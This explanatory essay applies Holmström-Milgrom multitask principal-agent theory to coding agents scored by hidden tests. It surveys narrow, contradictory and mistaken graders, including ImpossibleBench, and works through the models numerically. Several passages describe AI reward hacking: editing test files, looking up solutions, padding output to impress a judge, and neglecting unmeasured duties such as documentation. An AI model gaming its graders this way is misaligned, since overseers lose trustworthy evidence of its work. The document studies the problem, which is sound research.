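# Multitask principal-agent theory and the neglect of unmeasured duties

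## Mandates, graders and the gap between them

Multitask principal-agent theory is a branch of economics that studies workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. It predicts that a strong reward for the measurable duties draws effort away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) developed the theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with schoolteachers and factory workers in mind, but the same arrangement now occurs in software.

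Suppose a company asks a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, to write a library, a package of code that other programmers can reuse. The company also asks for documentation and tests to ship with the library, but it scores the result only by whether the code passes a hidden suite of tests that the agent cannot read. An agent that puts everything into a single demonstration program, with no documentation or tests of its own, can get the same score as an agent that did the whole job. In a similar case, described in *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents for a reusable library and scored them on 222 hidden tests.

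### Principals, agents and duties

Economists call the party that wants the work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. In the example, the company is the principal. Computer scientists use "agent" more narrowly, for a program that acts through tools, and the coding agent is an agent in both senses. Problems arise because the principal's and agent's interests may differ and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a clear analogue in AI, where the reward a designer writes down often differs from what people value.

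The mandate is everything the principal has told the agent to do, whether or not anyone checks it. For the library, it includes working code, a structure that others can reuse, documentation and tests. The grader is whatever turns the work into a score, such as an exam, a supervisor or a suite of tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that "scores some aspect of the agent's performance", so other aspects can go unscored. Working code is a measured duty because it affects the score. Documentation is an unmeasured duty because the agent can do it well, badly or not at all without changing the score.

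Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward rises with the score. It is zero for a fixed salary and high for a piece rate, which pays a factory worker for each item. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that a piece rate may raise output at the expense of quality, or lead workers to take poor care of shared machines. They also discussed a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the exam. Because incentive pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties as well as how hard they work, Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of some duties exist.

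The observation is older than the theory. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a collection of cases in which organisations did just that. Universities, for instance, hope that professors will not neglect their teaching, but reward them almost entirely for research. Kerr partly blamed managers' fondness for objective criteria, which tend to capture the simple and visible parts of a job. He did not offer a way to work out how strong a reward should be when the measure is incomplete. That came with the formal theory of contracts, for which Holmström shared the 2016 prize in economics with Oliver Hart, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page.

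### Why graders for coding agents are narrow

Kerr's managers could have observed lectures directly, but a developer who trains a coding agent needs scores for a very large number of attempts, which favours graders that a computer can run cheaply. Anthropic's guide distinguishes code-based graders, such as tests; model-based graders, in which a second language model judges the work; and human graders. Tests are fast, cheap and reproducible. A model-based grader often uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. It can handle open-ended work, but it costs more than tests and can give different verdicts on the same work. Human experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive.

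Developers have relied heavily on tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, describes how its developers rewarded solutions to programming problems using a fixed set of test cases. They avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because they had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a similar trade-off, in which tests scale well and are fairly hard to manipulate but cover "only a thin layer of intent", while language-model judges capture more of what the user wants but are easier to fool.

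The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists security, readability and human preference among the other objectives that researchers have tried to reward. Yet tests remain a common basis for training software agents. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that a pass/fail result cannot distinguish between attempts whose debugging differs greatly in quality. So a narrow grader like the one in the running example usually results from a reasonable decision about cost and reliability, and a company cannot widen it just by noticing that it is narrow.

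### How a grader shapes behaviour

A grader can affect an AI agent by taking part in the agent's training or by being present while it works.

The training route uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the process for customers who want to adapt a model to their own task (OpenAI is now winding the service down). The customer supplies a set of tasks and a grader. The model generates several answers to each task, and the grader gives each answer a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training continues until the tasks run out or the customer stops it.

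An unmeasured duty such as documentation does not affect the training signal in this loop. Many current algorithms compare each answer with the others in its group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the library, and three pass the hidden tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the group average is 3/8. In the simplest version of the method, each passing attempt receives an upward push of 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, and each failing attempt receives a downward push of 3/8. The three passing attempts receive the same push even if one has thorough documentation and the other two have none. Training also makes a well-documented attempt that fails a single test less likely, including its documentation.

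This arithmetic does not penalise documentation directly. Roughly, training will reduce documentation only if attempts that skip it pass more often. That could well happen, for example if the agent can produce only a limited amount of text per attempt and documentation takes up room that debugging needs. Whether it does happen has to be tested by experiment. The counterpart of incentive strength is how hard the developer optimises the model against the score, which increases with more rounds of training or a weaker penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour.

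The other route leaves the weights unchanged and gives the agent access to the grader, or to its verdicts, during the job. A coding agent may run a test suite, see which tests fail, repair the code and rerun the suite. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that Anthropic offers. The developer writes a task description for the agent and a rubric for a second model, which acts as grader. The grader compares each draft with the rubric and returns a list of faults, and the agent revises until a draft passes or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

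Their demonstration was a short research brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The rubric set out seven topics and strict rules for citations, which the grader enforced. It rejected the second draft because the agent had taken a company's net loss from a press release filed with the regulator, where the rubric required the annual or quarterly report itself. The agent found the right document, and the third draft passed. The grader worked as its designers hoped, but the agent's instructions also called for a one-page brief with no more than six sources, and the rubric had no criterion for either limit. The agent kept to six sources anyway. Its first draft ran to 7,607 characters and its second to 7,989, which in ordinary type is nearer two pages than one. The grader did not cause the excess, since most of it was there before any feedback arrived, but it gave the agent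 no reason to cut. One demonstration proves little about agents in general, but this one illustrates how easily even a carefully written rubric can leave a duty unmeasured.

The two routes can operate independently. A model may aim at a test suite it can access even if it never trained on that suite, and a model trained extensively against tests may carry its habits into a job where nobody runs any. An agent that can consult its grader is somewhat like a worker on a piece rate, who knows the rule and decides how to respond to it, although the agent earns nothing by passing. Training has no exact equivalent in an employment contract, because the score changes the agent itself. An experiment that gives or denies a trained model access to its tests therefore shows how the model responds to a grader in use, but not which part of training made it respond that way.

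### Narrow, contradictory and mistaken graders

The theory concerns a grader that is narrower than the mandate. Such a grader gives full marks to work that fulfils every instruction, but also to work that fulfils only the measured part. The agent never has to disobey to score well. In the study by Ma and colleagues, for instance, the original program that the agents had to reproduce passed all 222 tests. Any neglect must therefore have some other source, such as a shortage of time or attention.

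Narrow graders turn up in published benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks drawn from real software projects. The faults it lists include "low-coverage tests", which check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's automated review did so in 4.1%. Both figures probably understate the problem, because the engineers examined only the 286 tasks that a first filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, but a test that checks too little produces undeserved passes. The audit also covered only whether the tests checked the requested feature, while an employer's instructions may also require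 documentation and maintainability.

A grader can also contradict the mandate, so that no piece of work satisfies both. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this conflict on purpose by altering the tests for coding tasks, for example by changing the expected result of a counting function from 2 to 3. The researchers told the models to put the written instructions first, so a model could pass only by violating them. The conflict also arises by accident, as in one SWE-Bench Pro task where the description asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A pass under a contradictory grader is itself evidence of disobedience, but a pass under a narrow grader is compatible with both perfect obedience and gross neglect, so an investigator has to inspect the unmeasured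 duties separately.

Finally, a grader may measure the work incorrectly. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes many such errors in an older benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task was to add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so they failed correct solutions that used another name. A grader can also reward bad work, for example when a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer contains only one of the two elements it requires.

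*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of error from the limitations of the rubric itself. The distinction matters because a more careful judge will detect the missing element but will still overlook missing documentation if the rubric has no line for it.

Discussions of AI often call all of this reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as models settling on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. The term covers an agent that edits the test files or looks up the original solution online, and in those cases the score no longer shows that the code works. If an agent writes a library without documentation but passes the tests without cheating, the score does show that the code works, but it doesn't measure the missing documentation. Better security around the tests would not reduce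 this neglect.

### What remains to be established

In the theory, that neglect results from limited effort. When the reward for one duty rises, an agent gives up more by spending time on another, so it shifts effort toward the first. Economists call this effort substitution. But an AI agent might leave out the documentation for a different reason. Its baseline willingness may have been low, so that it would have written very little even if no reward had depended on the tests. Or it may treat the tests as the true definition of the job and the written instructions as background.

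The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the reward has drawn effort away from documentation, a weaker reward should bring some of it back. If the effort was never there, weakening the reward will not improve the documentation and may reduce the amount of working code. Rewarding documentation as well could help in either case, provided that someone can build a grader that recognises good documentation and is hard to fool. The open questions are therefore whether AI agents neglect their unmeasured duties for the reason the theory gives, and whether weaker or broader rewards cure the neglect.

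## The Holmström-Milgrom model and the case for weak rewards

Holmström and Milgrom built their 1991 model partly to solve a puzzle about wages. Earlier theory treated a job as a single task and implied that employers should tie pay to any informative measure of performance. Yet most employees receive fixed pay, even when some of their output is easy to count. The 1991 explanation is effort substitution. The case for weak rewards also depends on how much the worker would do without any reward, as the algebra shows.

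### The elements of the model

The agent chooses how much effort to give each duty. A teacher might spend t₁ hours a week on basic skills and t₂ hours on higher-order thinking, and t is the vector of these amounts. Effort has a personal cost to the agent, C(t), which rises more steeply the more the agent does, and a benefit to the principal, B(t).

The principal sees only signals of effort. The signal for basic skills, such as an exam result, is x₁ = t₁ + ε₁, where t₁ is effort on basic skills and ε₁ is random error with variance σ₁². A duty is unmeasured when its signal has infinite variance and so carries no information. Pay is linear in the signals, so with one measured duty the wage is α₁x₁ + β, where β is a fixed salary and α₁, the reward rate, measures the strength of the incentive.

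Because exam results depend partly on luck, a reward based on them makes the teacher's income uncertain. Holmström and Milgrom assume an agent who dislikes uncertainty to a degree r, and under their assumptions the uncertainty costs the agent ½rα₁²σ₁². The joint surplus of principal and agent is therefore

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα₁²σ₁².

The salary β does not appear in the surplus because it only moves money between the parties. Both can gain by choosing the reward rate that maximizes the surplus and then using the salary to divide it.

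Once the rates are fixed, the agent adds effort to each duty i until the marginal cost of that effort, Cᵢ(t), equals the rate paid for it, αᵢ. An unmeasured duty pays nothing extra, so the agent continues with it until its marginal cost reaches zero. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work, up to a limit, so marginal cost starts below zero. Most of the results below depend on this baseline willingness, without which the agent would put no effort into unmeasured duties.

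Holmström (2016) illustrates the reason for restricting the model to linear pay in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If the target has already been met, or is out of reach near the end of the month, the salesperson is tempted to hold sales back to get a head start on the next month's target. Under a constant rate, every sale earns the same amount, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying one. Holmström and Milgrom had proved in 1987 that a linear contract is optimal in a model where the agent keeps adjusting effort while watching results accumulate.

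If a job has a single duty and each unit of output is worth 1 to the principal, the best rate is 1/(1 + rσ²C″), where C″ is how fast marginal cost rises. If r, σ² and C″ all equal 1, the agent should receive half the value of each extra unit. If the agent does not mind risk or the measure is exact, the rate is 1 and the agent should receive the full value. The only reason to weaken the reward in a one-duty job is therefore to protect the agent from risk.

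### One measured duty and one unmeasured duty

Returning to the teacher, suppose exams measure basic skills but nothing measures higher-order thinking. If the best contract leaves the teacher giving some effort to both, the reward rate for basic skills must satisfy

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the marginal cost of each duty rises as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much an extra unit of one duty adds to the marginal cost of the other. C₁₂ is positive if the duties are substitutes, for example because they use the same limited hours.

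The numerator, B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, is the value to the principal of one extra unit of effort on basic skills, minus the loss from the neglect it causes. The extra unit gives the principal B₁ but raises the marginal cost of teaching thinking by C₁₂. The teacher had been teaching thinking up to the point where its marginal cost was zero, and must now cut back by C₁₂/C₂₂ units to return to that point. The principal loses B₂ for each unit cut.

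The denominator adjusts for risk. The expression in brackets is how much the reward rate must rise to get one more unit of effort on basic skills, allowing for the cutback in effort on other tasks. If the exam measures effort without error or the teacher is indifferent to risk, the denominator is 1 and only the numerator matters.

When the duties are substitutes, the best reward rate is lower than it would be for basic skills alone, and it falls further as the unmeasured duty becomes more valuable. Holmström suggests that something like this contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company was pressing its exploration arm for more aggressive results, which are easy to observe. Compliance with safety rules is harder to monitor, and a short delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry little risk.

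C₁₂ is negative when the duties are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier. Preparing a lesson on fractions might leave a teacher better equipped to set puzzles that use them. A reward for basic skills then increases effort on thinking as well, and the best rate is higher than it would be if basic skills were the only duty. The complementarity must lie in the teacher's costs, because the teacher's effort responds to those costs and to pay. It is not enough that pupils benefit more from each kind of teaching when they also get the other.

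### A worked example

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Let the cost of effort be ½(t₁² + t₂²) + 0.5·t₁t₂, and let the agent gain 1 from each unit of effort on either duty without any pay, perhaps from satisfaction in the work. There is no risk. Only duty 1 is measured. The agent's two conditions are

t₁ + 0.5t₂ − 1 = α₁ and t₂ + 0.5t₁ − 1 = 0.

Solving them for three reward rates gives the efforts below. The surplus columns show the principal's benefit plus the agent's satisfaction, minus the cost of effort.

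| Reward rate on duty 1 | Effort on duty 1 | Effort on duty 2 | Surplus if duty 2 is worth 3 and duty 1 is worth 1 | Surplus if both are worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The reward raises the agent's total effort from 1.33 to 1.67 and then to 2, but each additional unit of effort on the measured duty removes half a unit from the unmeasured one. If the measured duty is worth 1 per unit and the unmeasured duty 3, the principal loses 1.5 for every 1 gained, and flat pay is the best of the three contracts. If both duties are worth 1, the principal loses only 0.5 for every 1 gained, so some reward is worthwhile.

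The reward should still be less than full strength. At a rate of 1, the agent receives the whole value of the measured duty, so the last bit of effort on it costs about as much as it is worth, and the parties lose almost nothing by giving it up. The effort that returns to the unmeasured duty is worth much more than it costs. Cutting the rate from 1 to 0.9 raises the surplus from 2.00 to 2.06, and the surplus keeps rising until the rate reaches 0.5, which matches the formula.

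With the unmeasured duty worth 3, the formula gives a rate of 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is a fine for good measured performance. The fine would lead the agent to put all effort into the unmeasured duty and raise the surplus to 3.50. Few employers could use such a rate, because agents can usually lower their own scores without effort. A teacher fined for high marks could tell pupils to leave the last page blank. Holmström and Milgrom point out that when agents can do this, zero can be the best rate even for a valuable duty with a perfectly reliable measure.

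The duties become complements if the sign of the interaction is reversed, so that the cost includes −0.5·t₁t₂. Flat pay now produces an effort of 2 on each duty, while a rate of 1 produces 3.33 on the measured duty and 2.67 on the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured duty is worth 3, the best rate is 2.5, well above the full value of the measured duty, because rewarding the measured duty is also the only available way to encourage the unmeasured one.

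Flat pay is the best of the three contracts in the first surplus column, but it's far from ideal. If the principal could measure both duties and pay their full value, the agent would put 4 units into duty 2 and none into duty 1, for a surplus of 8. Weakening the reward recovers only a small part of the surplus lost because one duty can't be measured.

### The home contractor

In the example the best rate depends on the numbers. Holmström and Milgrom also prove a general result, their Proposition 1, in which it is always zero. It concerns a contractor who is renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time. Courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice matter too, but nobody can measure them. The model adds three assumptions:

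- An hour on one duty tires the contractor exactly as much as an hour on the other, so cost depends only on total hours.
- The contractor will work up to some positive number of hours without extra pay.
- If the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured duty, the whole job is worth nothing, however quickly it finishes.

The proof compares flat pay with a bonus and then with a fine. Suppose the contractor would willingly work 40 hours on the job for a fixed price. All hours are equally tiring, so the contractor does not mind how they are divided among tasks and will agree when the homeowner asks for the most valuable mix. Pay does not depend on any signal, so the contractor bears no risk.

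Now the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time. The contractor finds an hour of careful detail as burdensome as an hour of hurrying, but only hurrying earns the bonus, so the contractor moves every hour into speed and may work longer as well. Careful detail, the unmeasured duty, gets no time, and the job is worth nothing without it. The contractor's work is no less burdensome than before, because 40 hours was already the least burdensome amount, so the two parties together are worse off.

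A fine for finishing on time makes the contractor stop caring about speed altogether. The homeowner could have requested that division of effort at the fixed price but chose not to, so the fine brings no improvement. The only remaining option is a reward rate of zero.

The proof does not require the contractor to dislike risk. If r is zero, the cost of risk disappears, but the bonus still reduces the value of the job to nothing. In the one-duty theory, the same contractor should receive the full value of extra output. A company's ability to absorb swings in its income therefore does not generally justify strong rewards, and neither does a more accurate measure of speed.

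Taken literally, the proposition implies that a bonus of one cent would ruin the renovation, because it treats hours spent on different duties as perfect substitutes and the agent therefore puts all of them into whichever duty pays even slightly more. In the worked example, the duties are imperfect substitutes, and neglect grows gradually as the bonus rises. The proposition is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

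As evidence, Holmström and Milgrom observe that bonuses for timely completion are surprisingly rare in home renovation, although delays are common and can be very disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often include them. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality. They acknowledge a competing explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a completion date hard to enforce. The pattern fits the model, but it is also consistent with this other explanation.

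The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured duty is essential. If it were not, a homeowner might reasonably accept curt service in return for an early finish. Holmström and Milgrom's second proposition covers a milder case, in which the values of the two duties add together. Flat pay is then best for an employee if the hours the employee gives willingly, when well divided between the two duties, are worth at least as much as the best result from paying for either duty alone. That condition can fail when the unmeasured duty is minor or the employee gives few hours willingly.

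### What happens without baseline willingness

Flat pay relies on the worker's willingness to supply some effort and to direct it where the principal asks. Economists could ignore this willingness in models with one duty because it did not change the best contract. With several duties, it can determine whether flat pay works.

If the home contractor will do nothing without extra pay, a fixed price produces no work, and a bonus for speed makes the contractor work only on speed, which is worthless by itself. No reward rate produces a job worth having. The proof that flat pay is better also fails, because it relied on the value of the hours the contractor would work willingly.

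If the agent in the worked example gains nothing from unpaid effort, reward rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 yield 0, 0.5 and 1 units on the measured duty and none on the other. The surplus is 0, 0.38 and 0.50, whether the unmeasured duty is worth 3 or 300. A full-strength reward is best because there is no effort on the unmeasured duty for it to displace. The formula would still give −0.5 for a duty worth 3, but it doesn't apply here because it holds only when the agent puts some effort into both duties.

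Low willingness can have nearly the same effect as none. Suppose the agent gains 0.25 per unit of unpaid effort instead of 1, and the unmeasured duty is again worth 3. Flat pay gives a surplus of 0.71 and a full-strength reward gives 0.78, but the surplus falls to a low of 0.50 when the reward rate is 0.25. Halving the full-strength reward therefore loses measured work and gains nothing in return, because the agent resumes the unmeasured duty only when the rate is below 0.25. Flat pay gives a higher surplus than the full-strength reward once willingness exceeds about 0.29. A trial of a slightly weaker reward could therefore fail even though removing the reward altogether would succeed, and the reverse is also possible.

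In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) found a related sensitivity in a model of a manager who oversees several projects. The best contracts in their model are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes can make effort collapse.

The assumption about how the agent divides effort is separate from the one about how much effort the agent supplies. The home contractor follows instructions because every division of the 40 hours is equally comfortable. The agent in the worked example prefers an equal split and chooses it on flat pay, although the principal would much rather have all the effort go to the duty worth 3. Removing a reward removes only the distortion that the reward created, so a salaried teacher who enjoys drilling arithmetic may neglect discussion even without a bonus for exam scores.

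Despite these conditions, Holmström argues in his lecture that within firms it is typically best to avoid strong financial incentives, and sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. He once held the opposite view. In his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, he proposed that factories compete for investment funds through something like a market, a proposal he now counts among his mistakes. He prefers weak rewards partly because firms have other ways to direct work, several of which the 1991 paper analyses.

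### Splitting the job

If strong rewards for one duty harm another, the principal can give the duties to different people. Holmström and Milgrom model an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers and can measure performance on some tasks more accurately than on others. They find that the employer should give one worker all the tasks that are easier to measure, with strong rewards, and give the other worker the rest, with weaker rewards and a lighter workload.

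Each worker needs roughly the same reward rate on every task, or will drop the tasks that pay less. Grouping tasks by how accurately they are measured therefore lowers the cost of risk, because the strong rewards can be kept to the accurate measures. Consider four tasks of equal length, two with an error variance of 1 and two with a variance of 9. One worker has a reward rate of 1 and the other a rate of 0.5. The cost of risk is proportional to the square of the rate times the variance. If the worker with the higher rate takes the two accurately measured tasks, the total is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. If each worker takes one task of each kind, the total is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5.

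The model also implies that workers should not share a task. Rewarding a worker for a task exposes that worker to the risk of measurement error, and rewarding two workers for the same task exposes both to it.

Holmström suggests that in schools, teachers who specialise in social and other hard-to-measure skills could take on more of that work without being accountable for narrow test results. But many duties cannot be divided between workers. A factory worker produces quantity and quality in the same motions, and can always work faster by taking less care. Holmström and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates the employer's freedom to regroup tasks. Dividing tasks also does not make workers willing to do them, so the employer still needs a specialist who will do the work on a salary when nobody can measure it.

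### Restricting other activities

An employer who weakens a reward also gives the worker less reason to do the job instead of something else. Rules against other activities can partly make up for this. In this part of the model, the worker can spend time on private activities, and the employer can permit or forbid each one but cannot limit the time spent on it. A ban on personal phone calls, for example, is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours.

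Suppose an hour on the job is worth 1 to the employer, and t hours on a private project are worth 2√t to the worker. The worker stays with the project until another hour there is worth less than the reward rate for an hour on the job. At a rate of 0.8, the worker spends 1.56 hours on the project, which are worth 2.50 to the worker and would have been worth 1.56 to the employer. The employer should allow the project and pay correspondingly less. At a rate of 0.4, the worker spends 6.25 hours on the project, which are worth 5 to the worker and would have been worth 6.25 to the employer, so a ban is better for the two together.

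The project is the same in both cases, but the weaker reward has made it too attractive. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission has more freedom during the day than an official on a fixed salary, and why bureaucracies have so many rules. Their model also predicts that pay will depend more on performance for people who work from home.

Restrictions of this kind bring effort back to the job as a whole, but they do not determine how a worker divides that effort between measured and unmeasured duties. They therefore supplement flat pay but cannot replace it.

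### Changing who owns the asset

Some unmeasured duties involve looking after something valuable. A delivery driver's employer can count parcels but may struggle to measure the wear each week's driving adds to the van. If the company owns the van, a strong reward per parcel encourages the driver to neglect it, and in the model the best contract is a fixed wage. If the driver owns the van, neglect reduces the driver's own wealth, so a strong reward per parcel is safe. It is also necessary, because an owner with little to gain from deliveries would drive too cautiously.

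Owning the asset gives the agent a stake in a duty that no contract can measure. But the agent also bears the risk that the asset will lose value for unrelated reasons. Agent ownership works best when that risk is small, the measure of output is accurate and the agent does not mind uncertainty.

Fast-food chains fit the prediction well. At the time of the 1991 paper, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise very similar.

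The other main evidence comes from Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who studied sales forces in the electronics industry in the 1980s. As Holmström recounts, independent representatives worked entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while employed salespeople had fixed wages and could not. Firms were more likely to employ their own staff where performance was hard to evaluate or where activities other than selling were important. This supports the idea that measurement problems shape jobs, but it doesn't show which mechanism is responsible. Holmström and Milgrom offer two explanations in their 1991 paper, one based on who owns the goodwill of customers and the other on the employer's power to forbid outside work.

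Holmström and Milgrom (1994) argued in *The Firm as an Incentive System* that strong rewards, ownership of assets and freedom from direct control reinforce one another, so jobs that have one should tend to have the others. On this view, an employer who copies an independent contractor's commission rate without also granting the contractor's ownership and freedom is likely to be disappointed.

### Auditing after visible success

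These remedies all assume that nobody assesses the unmeasured duty. Sinclair-Desgagné's *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (1999) relaxes that assumption and reaches a different conclusion about weak rewards. In his scheme, the principal appraises the less tangible duties only after seeing high performance on the visible ones. A homeowner might inspect the workmanship only if the renovation finishes on time, and pay generously if the workmanship is also good.

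Finishing early is then worth more to a contractor who has also worked carefully, and careful work pays off only if the job finishes on time. The audit makes the two duties complements rather than substitutes for the contractor, so a stronger reward encourages both. Someone must be able to judge the workmanship at the audit, so the scheme suits duties that are too expensive to check routinely, but not duties that nobody can assess.

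## When a broader measure helps and when it does not

Sinclair-Desgagné's audit helps because it brings a neglected duty into the contract. A principal can also do this more directly by paying for a score that covers more of the job. But a broader score isn't necessarily better, because paying for it may also reward things the principal doesn't want.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that tie pay to something other than what the principal values. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result, even when the agent does not mind risk. Signals of some duties are too noisy to use in the 1991 model, whereas in Baker's model a score can be perfectly accurate and still reward the wrong mix of work. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie developed the standard version of Baker's model in 1994, and Baker gave it a geometric interpretation in 2002.

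### Congruity as an angle

Suppose an agent puts efforts t₁, t₂, … into several duties. Each unit of effort on duty i is worth bᵢ to the principal and adds gᵢ to the agent's score, so the work is worth b·t = b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … and earns a score of g·t = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + …. Effort costs the agent ½(t₁² + t₂² + …), so the duties are equally costly and work on one makes no other harder. There is no noise.

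If each point of score pays α, the agent works on duty i until its marginal cost, tᵢ, equals its reward, αgᵢ. Effort is therefore t = αg. The score determines the mix of work, and the reward rate determines only the amount. The surplus is

b·t − ½t·t = α(b·g) − ½α²(g·g).

The best rate is α = (b·g)/(g·g), which gives a surplus of ½(b·g)²/(g·g). If the principal could pay for value itself, g would equal b and the surplus would be ½(b·b). Dividing the first surplus by the second gives the share that the score captures:

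(b·g)² / ((b·b)(g·g)) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between b and g, drawn as arrows. The share is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Economists call this alignment congruity. The lengths of the arrows do not affect the share, because the principal can offset them with the reward rate. An exam marked out of 100 needs a tenth of the rate per point of the same exam marked out of 10. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, calls this scaling "intuitive but uninteresting" and treats alignment as the key to the model.

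In this model, the agent does nothing without a reward, and working on one duty makes the others no harder or easier. A narrow score therefore fails to encourage the unmeasured duties but does not draw effort away from them. If the agent would willingly give some effort to every duty even without a reward, cos²θ is the share of the possible improvement over flat pay that the score achieves.

### Three duties and some padding

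Suppose the company from the running example values working code, documentation and tests equally, at 1 per unit of effort. Then b = (1, 1, 1) and the attainable surplus is 1.5.

| Grader | Points per unit of effort (g) | Best reward rate | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one duty | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/3 |
| Sees two duties | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Overall score, all three duties | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
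| Overall score that also rewards padding | (1, 1, 1, 2) | 3/7 | 3/7 |

In the last row, the agent has discovered a fourth activity, padding. It is worth nothing to the company but raises the overall score at twice the rate of a real duty, perhaps because long documents impress the judge. The value list becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), so b·g is still 3, but g·g rises from 3 to 7 and the share falls to 9/21, or 3/7. The company would do better with the grader that ignores one duty.

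Even at the best rate, the agent puts twice as much effort into padding as into any real duty. The company has to lower the rate because the reward now encourages some waste along with real work. If it keeps the rate at 1, the surplus is −0.5, which is worse than offering no reward. A company that adopts a broad score and rewards it as strongly as a clean one can therefore lose more than it would by accepting neglect.

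The damage grows with the square of the rate at which the score rewards padding. If padding earns as much as a real duty, the broad score still yields 3/4 of the surplus, which is more than the two-duty grader yields. It yields less than the two-duty grader once padding earns more than about 1.22 times as much as a duty, and less than the one-duty grader above about 2.45 times. A broader measure therefore helps only if the added measurement tracks value and is hard to game.

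The *U.S. News* rankings of American law schools are a broad measure that schools have still gamed. As Ederer, Holden and Meyer recount in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), the published formula combined reputation, selectivity, job placement and faculty resources. Some schools enrolled fewer full-time students to raise their median test score, and created make-work jobs for their graduates to raise their employment figures.

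Checking whether the score has gone along with good work in the past may not reveal such weaknesses, as an example from Gibbons shows. Let value be t₁ + ε and the score be t₂ + ε, where ε is luck that affects both. The two are correlated, yet paying for the score increases only t₂, which adds no value. Similarly, easy programming tasks might produce both sound code and polished explanations, so that a judge's marks for polish predict sound code. Rewarding those marks could still produce only more polish. The principal needs to know how the score and the value change when the agent changes its behaviour.

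### Keeping the scores separate

In the padding example, everything must go into one score. Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, distinguish between paying to replace a measure with a better-aligned one and paying for an additional measure that the contract can use alongside the existing one. They apply this distinction to the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures that many companies use to track their performance.

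Suppose the company has both the two-duty grader and the overall score that rewards padding. The best contract pays 0.8 per point from the grader and 0.2 per point of the overall score. The agent then gives 1 unit of effort to each of the two duties the grader measures, 0.2 to the third duty and 0.4 to padding. This captures 73% of the attainable surplus, compared with 67% for the grader alone, so the overall score is worth using, but only with a small weight. Without noise, an extra measure can't make a principal who sets the weights correctly worse off, because the principal can give it zero weight.

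Measuring even the padding can be useful. If the company can count it separately and deducts the 2 points it earns, the overall score again captures everything. But this works only against padding the company has foreseen, and an agent may find another kind.

A principal who wants additional measures can invest in them directly or delegate the job to a supervisor. Thiele compares these options in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*. In the model, delegation is better when the measure available for free is sufficiently incongruent.

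### Duties that interact

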